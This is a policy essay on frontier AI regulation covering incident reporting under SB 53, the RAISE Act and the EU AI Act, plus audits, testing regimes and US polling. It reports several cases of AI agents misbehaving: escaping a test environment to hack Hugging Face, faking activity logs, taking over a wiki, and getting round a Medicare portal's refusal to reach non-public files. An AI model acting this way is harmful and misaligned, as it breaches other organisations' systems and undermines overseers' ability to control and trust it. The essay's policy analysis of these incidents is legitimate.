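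The revenue threshold protects small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train an extremely capable model and have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but no risk assessment. New York first defined large developers by computing, but switched to revenue in the amended version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be necessary. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

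California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside assessment, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, one that promises little runs less risk of a fine than one that promises a lot. New York requires a description "in detail", which helps only a little. Critics of regulation can accept this arrangement because companies choose their own methods, while people who fear extinction may accept it as a first step toward rules on what those methods must achieve.

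The framework also covers only "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition would not cover a model rejecting thousands of job applicants because of their race. The EU's rules are broader. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights among the risks that providers must address, alongside weapons and loss of control.

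### Who gets to see it

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries. This suits national-security advocates, who do not want adversaries to read them, but does little to help people who want outside scientists to check a company's reasoning.

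SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES share incident reports with the federal government, but it contains no similar permission for the internal-use summaries, so even other officials may not see them. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets the state's new AI office share both. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes restrictions on sharing because a state agency with limited authority can do little with the information alone.

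Both states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This is close to what Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. It is a sensible compromise as long as somebody can check whether the redactions were necessary, but SB 53 provides for no routine check.

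Ball and Kokotajlo also agreed on protecting whistleblowers, but the two states' laws differ on this. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of a danger that breaks no law. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

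### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois has adopted it too. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

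The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm done, including one person's death, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The two definitions would therefore collect different events:

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model's cyberattack causes $2 billion in damage | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer, but nobody is harmed | Report only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no report |
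| A chatbot's medical advice leads to one user's death | No report unless the developer had lost control of the model | Report |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race | No report | Probably report |

Someone worried about extinction would learn most from the second event, and someone worried about present harms would learn most from the last two, so both could support "incident reporting" but want almost entirely different reports.

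In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which raised the question of whether the fourth category applied. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke this deception. But they doubted that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a Cal OES official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to prove but does not settle how much the risk has increased.

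That last condition defeats much of the purpose of agreeing on a rule instead of a risk estimate. Ann, who thinks catastrophe fairly likely, could see 700 agents joining an attack as strong evidence of greater danger. Ben could see the same event as software cheating on a test. They would have to settle their original dispute to decide whether the law required a report, and the company would be the first to make that decision.

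Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the same hack was reportable in the EU, though future hacks may not be. The two systems also differed on another case. Between May and July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned a German wiki for programmers into their own message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. SB 53 did not cover the case, according to Mission Local.

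### How soon, and in public or private

Both states require companies to disclose a critical safety incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice, followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. This would suit both people who need a fast warning and people who want a complete account.

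Confidentiality is harder to compromise on. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in both states, and the authorities will publish only anonymous, combined figures once a year. Companies may report more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. But the two groups' 2025 common-ground essay favored getting information about incidents to the public quickly, and outside researchers cannot learn from an annual total how a model escaped.

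### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website run by the Australian government, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The website provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the sequence:

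- **18 June:** During an internal test of its capabilities, the agent was researching public spending on medicine when the portal refused it some information. It got around the block, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.
- **11 August:** OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its models' past misbehavior.
- **10 September:** OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws.

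According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed combined health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, the controls the agent got around were the Australian government's, and nothing made public shows that it deceived OpenAI. If a report had been required, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 26 August. New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach would not have qualified under it anyway because it uses the same definition. If the law had applied, its 72-hour deadline would have ended on 14 August, assuming OpenAI understood on the first day what had happened.

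The EU case is less clear. The AI Office already had its enforcement powers when OpenAI discovered the breach, but the harm was small and outside Europe. Lawyers also dispute how far the AI Act reaches in such cases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the breach did count as a serious incident, a 30-day wait would be hard to describe as "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have made the deadline 16 August.

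None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports would have gone to Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and Australia would have depended on officials there to pass them on. A shorter deadline would not have helped with the first 54 days either, because every deadline starts only once the company knows something. Laws meant to give early warning therefore also need to require companies to monitor for incidents.

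Most supporters of incident reporting would have found a report on this case useful, whether they were concerned about the agent treating a refusal as an obstacle, the weakness in a government system or the possible threat to medical privacy. Yet neither state's definition covers the case.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Medicare breach seems to fit that description. OpenAI had known about the breach for 13 days when Constantin (2026) described the request in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* on 24 August. It did not tell Australia until 17 days after that.

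### Evidence so far, and objections

There is little evidence on whether the laws work. At a hearing on 10 August, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Cal OES does not have to produce its first annual summary of incidents until 2027. The most detailed information about the Hugging Face hack came from OpenAI and investigators it invited. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

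One objection to transparency rules is that companies will disclose selectively. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company can still mislead people less directly by choosing what to investigate. Letting officials demand documents is a better answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office demanded documents after it found that the material OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents was insufficient.

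The paperwork objection is weak against current state laws, which require an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The objection would be stronger against a law that collected everything people might want to know. If thousands of agents edited a wiki without permission, for example, such a law would have to specify whether the company files one report or thousands. Arnold and Llerena propose reducing the paperwork by letting companies combine reports and file many of them periodically.

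Small firms have even less reason to object in California. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. People who think a small firm could build something dangerous have a stronger objection.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step but argues that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ball was one of the report's advisers. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

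Agreement on transparency is substantive where it requires the largest companies to publish a framework and follow it. People with very different risk estimates can all check whether the framework exists and use it, though they have not agreed on how good it must be. Agreement on incident reporting is less substantive, because the state laws are clearest about disasters that officials would probably hear about anyway. Legislators could strengthen it by requiring reports of events that anyone can recognize, such as a model entering another organization's computers without permission, instead of "materially increased catastrophic risk". People with different risk estimates could then agree that a report was due even if they disagreed about what the break-in meant.

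## Pre-deployment testing and research funding

Incident reports are of little use to someone who thinks the first serious incident could be too catastrophic to recover from. Testing before release is meant to find the danger earlier, and it has supporters on most sides of the debate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had disagreed in print about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for.

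People who support testing may still disagree about what to test for, who should run the tests, who should see the results and what should happen after a bad result. They can put off most of these arguments until someone drafts a law.

### What people want from a test

People who fear a loss of control want to know whether a model deceives its developers or resists being shut down. National-security advocates worry more about hacking and biological weapons. People who put present harms first might ask whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, and many business customers mainly want to know whether it works. A company can appeal to several of these groups at once. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, a Microsoft executive says that tests show whether systems work as intended and help the company stay ahead of cyberattacks. But testers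 have limited time, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on the most severe potential harms.

Developers know their models best but have an interest in passing them. Government testers can use secret information, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets them see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. People who fear overregulation may trust a private auditor more than an agency, but the auditor will usually depend on the developer for its fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that publicly funded research centers such as MIT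 Lincoln Laboratory, which do not rely on developers' money, could check the standards for federal hacking tests.

Supporters of testing disagree about who should see the results, much as they do about companies' risk summaries. Security officials prefer secrecy, outside scientists want to check the method, and customers want to know which product to avoid.

They differ most over what should follow a bad result. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways a failed test could lead to a pause in development. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with each other to pause. They could share one auditor and all pause if any of their models failed. Or a law could require them to run the tests and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. Nate Soares would presumably want at least the legal requirement, while a critic of regulation might accept only the voluntary version.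 Bailey wants responses fixed in advance, but says that giving the government early access to models should not mean letting it control releases.

### What the current arrangements require

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who examines it | Who sees the results | Compulsory? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing agreements | National-security capabilities and risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Mainly the government and the developer | No | Voluntary improvements |
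| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency deciding which models count | Classified, shared with developers "as appropriate" | No | No required response |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a developer follows its own safety framework | An independent auditor the developer hires | The public, in redacted form | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Possible fine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Risks of AI systems, or compliance with state law | Auditors that meet state criteria | No duty to publish | No | No required response |
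| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Weapons, loss of control, civil liberties, labor markets and more | Department of Energy | The developer, with findings for Congress | Yes | A report and recommendations |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Outside organizations | Not settled | No | Not settled |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all the major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and bills to establish it permanently had not passed by May, so a later administration could drop the work without repealing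 a law.

Tom's Hardware also reports that in early May the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that nothing in that part authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance.

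The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for these models and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The public cannot check for mistakes either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

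Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Advocates tried and failed to get audits into the California and New York laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5.

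The Illinois audit, however, checks whether a company did what its own framework promised rather than testing the model itself, so a company that promised little could pass with a dangerous model. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster mentions no power to stop a release because of a bad audit. A developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as the developer's addresses and owners.

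California chose a weaker arrangement. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the new standards as relevant but not conclusive, so a cautious company might want one anyway. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, warns of "real threats to humanity" and calls the law a "voluntary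 flexible framework". The law is a mild response to threats of that kind, and the Senate approved the final version with no votes against it.

In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers to take part in a testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no safety criteria for release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did very badly in testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported instead that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met such criteria.

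The bill's list of dangers is broad enough to include something that matters to almost every supporter. It covers scheming by AI systems and threats to infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A laboratory cannot measure a model's effect on the labor market before release, because that depends on how many employers use it and what for. The definition of a loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The testers would have to decide which of these concerns to take seriously.

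### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can follow a model's development, while an ordinary tester might see only the finished product. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

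Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. This rule is sensible because a firm that could lose a larger contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its evaluation fee is guaranteed.

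METR has fewer such ties. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six METR researchers are too few to audit a frontier lab. Anthropic has compared evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

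Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to be willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

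A METR study of Anthropic, which began before the September promise and is separate from it, gives some idea of what access can achieve. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have established this from released models alone. But Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the exact causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. He accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers may well be sound, but Anthropic, the company under examination, decided how much to remove because of it.

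### Why people agree on measuring more than on stopping

Ann and Ben both valued a test because its result could change what they each did, but that depended on having a response with little downside. Suppose instead that no safeguard would work, and the only way to prevent 100 units of harm is to cancel the release and lose 50 units of benefit. Canceling then makes sense only if the chance of danger is above 50%. A bad test result raises Ann's estimate of that chance from 30% to 79% and Ben's from 2% to 15.5%, so she would cancel and he would still go ahead.

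The test is therefore useless to Ben, who would release the model whatever the result, and to anyone whose estimate starts below 10%. Ann still gains from it because it lowers her expected loss from 30 to 20. A coalition for testing can thus lose its less worried members if a halt is the only remedy, so lawmakers who want to keep those members have a reason to leave the remedy vague.

Reactions to METR's study show that people can accept a measurement and still disagree about what to do. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he treated the study as an argument for outside evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz also accepted its central finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but wrote that time was running out and that one way to avoid disaster would be to stop the labs. He quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the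 "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said only that the company would soon report where it stood.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes compulsory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, after which the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism, and his own company's experience shows why. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian". A critic of regulation could reasonably conclude from the same dispute that no official should have the power to block a model.

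Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws first because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. He changed his position after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved dangerously good at finding ways into computer systems. Evidence can therefore turn support for measuring risks into support for stopping. But Amodei had expected serious danger all along, and someone who started where Ben did might need much more evidence.

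The government may restrict AI models even when a testing law gives it no power to do so. The administration restricted Anthropic's two models days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed mandatory preclearance, and Bailey adds that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Opponents of a power to block releases might be better off with a narrow, written one than with an unwritten one that officials can use as they like.

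### Who supports research funding, and why

Public research funding places fewer demands on companies than any test does, and each supporter can hope it will pay for the work they care about. Scientists want to understand how neural networks reach their answers. Businesses want AI that makes fewer mistakes. Security officials want their country to stay ahead, and NIST says CAISI's agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". People who fear losing control of AI want better ways to supervise powerful systems.

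The agreement weakens once somebody has to divide the money. Bailey wants CAISI "adequately funded" but names no sum, so one legislator may have $20 million in mind and another $2 billion. The agreement is incompletely specified, much like a duty of "reasonable care". Amodei would like governments to collect far more data on jobs lost to AI, which would help economists but would not reveal a deceptive model. The June executive order instead directs budget officials to find out whether existing grant programs have money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities.

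Companies that fund AI safety research can direct it toward the problems that matter most to their own products. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A public program could pay for work that no developer wants done, such as tests designed to expose weaknesses in every developer's models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay them. Illinois has partly addressed this for its own officials through SB 315, which makes large developers share the state agency's administrative costs.

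### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

A tool that finds flaws in a hospital's software will help the hospital repair them, but it could also help an attacker exploit them. Grants for vulnerability detection may therefore improve the hacking ability that the government wants to test. National-security advocates could accept this if defenders got the tools first, and the June order tries to give trusted partners early access. Someone who wants AI progress to slow down would have more reason to object.

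Work on reliability presents a similar problem. A company may be unwilling to let an AI agent handle payments if it makes a mistake once in 100 transactions. If researchers reduced that to once in 100,000, customers would be safer, but companies would hand over many more decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could welcome this as part of gradual adoption, while Soares might think it brought the most dangerous systems closer. Better supervision methods are harder for him to reject, but they too could lead a developer to believe it was safe to train a more powerful system.

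Nearly any knowledge about AI can help both to control it and to improve it, so safety research can still be useful even if it also makes AI more capable. Funders can favor work that would help control a system more than it would help build one, such as research on detecting deception. They would still need to weigh these effects for each project, and people with different estimates of the risk would sometimes disagree.

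### Funding in place of rules

A legislator who opposes compulsory testing can vote for research funding and tell worried voters that something is being done. Casper and colleagues' warning about industries that call for more evidence to delay regulation applies here too. But research can also lead to rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including possible licensing requirements, based on the testing program's findings.

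Rules can also be a poor substitute for funding. The same bill would require the Department of Energy to start testing within 90 days, but it provides no money for testers and only calls for the department to suggest later whether more funding is necessary. If the department lacked the staff, developers could comply fully and still be left waiting for an evaluation. The bill does not specify whether they could release their models in the meantime.

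## Public support across political parties

Illinois representatives approved compulsory audits with no votes against, and surveys suggest that most Americans, including most Republicans, also want more regulation of AI. Many AI polls come from groups that campaign on the issue and choose questions that suit their campaigns. Gallup, Pew Research Center and university researchers have less at stake in the answers, so their figures deserve more weight.

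### What people want

In June and July 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said too little and 8% said too much. A year earlier, Gallup had asked people to choose between keeping the rules that make AI safe and protect data, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. According to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Gallup survey dates come from Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026). The table also includes a broader question from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about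 AI in daily life* (2025).

| Survey | Sample and dates | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | US adults, 25 April–5 May 2025 | Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, 9–15 June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Not separate | 50% |
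| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, 17 February–20 March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 9 points on Gallup's question and 22 on Annenberg's latest one. The wording may explain part of the difference. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a Republican administration.

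The evidence is weaker for specific policies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, found 89% support for making companies publish safety test results, 89% for independent review before release, and 81% for letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Verasight broke the answers down by age but not by party. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a "formal review process" before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2026). The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another campaign group, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing, and 12%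 wanted no testing before release.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, even though AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. Party still made some difference in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey about moderating AI output. Supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four kinds of moderation, which included measures for safety and against bias.

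### Which worries lie behind the support

Surveys show what Democrats and Republicans worry about more clearly than they show why either group wants regulation. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in various areas over the next ten years, and these are the shares that expected a negative one:

| Area | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 68% | 65% |
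| Children's safety online | 66% | 56% | 57% |
| Jobs | 66% | 57% | 50% |
| Environment | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| US competition with China (February–March) | 47% | 36% | 40% |

Privacy is the most common of these worries in every group, and the parties differ most on the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did not publish how people with each worry answered the question about regulation, so its results don't show whether Republicans want regulation to protect children. Among Republicans, 57% expect AI to harm children's safety and 58% think there is too little regulation, but as few as 15% might hold both views.

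Verasight's survey covered loss of control and corporate power, which Annenberg did not ask about. In it, 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, about as many as were very concerned about job losses (47%) or biological and chemical weapons (48%). Only 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China. On corporate power, 43% thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that majorities in both parties, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, believe AI will threaten the future of humanity.

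Support for AI rules is linked to distrust of AI. Gallup found that 30% of people who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. Personal experience of AI seems to matter less. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, as did 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. General distrust is therefore a better-supported explanation than any particular worry, but these are only correlations, and they do not show whether it holds within each party.

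Other accounts of voters' motives are guesses. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, who thought voters were angry because the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connected their frustration to an older distrust of technology companies. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man offered data to distinguish between them.

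There is some evidence that a real incident can make warnings about loss of control more persuasive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups run by a consultancy. Participants in the first round dismissed catastrophic risks as conjecture. For the second round, the consultants replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. However, focus groups are small, and the people in the second round might already have been more worried.

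The Institute for Family Studies, which supports testing, found that voters backed testing AI for national security about as much as testing it for effects on families. A politician could use either reason to defend the same testing law, but the equal support doesn't show which reason matters more to any individual voter.

### How firm the support is

Gallup's question is useful because it mentions that safety rules might slow AI development. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both American leadership and those rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 poll that asked about this conflict more directly. Most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less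 favorable to regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave likely voters arguments against regulation before asking them to choose between policies. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The last result suggests that many people support standards partly because they oppose doing nothing.

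People who give Gallup the same answer in support of "slower" AI development may disagree about how long a delay they would accept. Ben, who thinks the risk is low, might accept a week, while Ann might accept two years. A pollster would learn more about how much they agree by asking whether they would accept a one-year delay for a new medical system.

Agreement also weakens when questions become more specific. In Gallup's survey, 97% said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to make them, and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Independent experts were the most popular choice for testing AI before release, at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and each company at 37%. People could choose more than one answer, so some may have wanted all three. Politicians who cite the 97% figure to support government testing are claiming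 much more agreement than Gallup found.

Verasight's figures are high partly because people could support or oppose each of the three measures but could not say they were unsure. Verasight did offer that option when it asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, and 49% chose the government, 15% the companies, and 35% were not sure. By comparison, 81% supported letting the government block a risky system, although the two questions are not identical.

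About two-thirds of respondents also supported a much more radical proposal, which would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Some may have considered it carefully, but others would probably have supported any proposal to restrain AI companies.

Many people also know little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 19% of adults who had not used AI in the past month had heard nothing about it, yet only 2% of them were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate it. Battiston and colleagues also found limited factual knowledge of AI and automation. Neither Annenberg nor Verasight asked what people knew about existing rules, so someone who said "too little" might want more than California's SB 53 requires or might never have heard of it. President Trump's June order on voluntary testing came between Annenberg's two surveys, but the share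 who said "too little" did not fall.

### The 2026 elections

People can support AI regulation without basing their vote on it. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI last among the issues that drove people's votes in November 2026, at 1%. But when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

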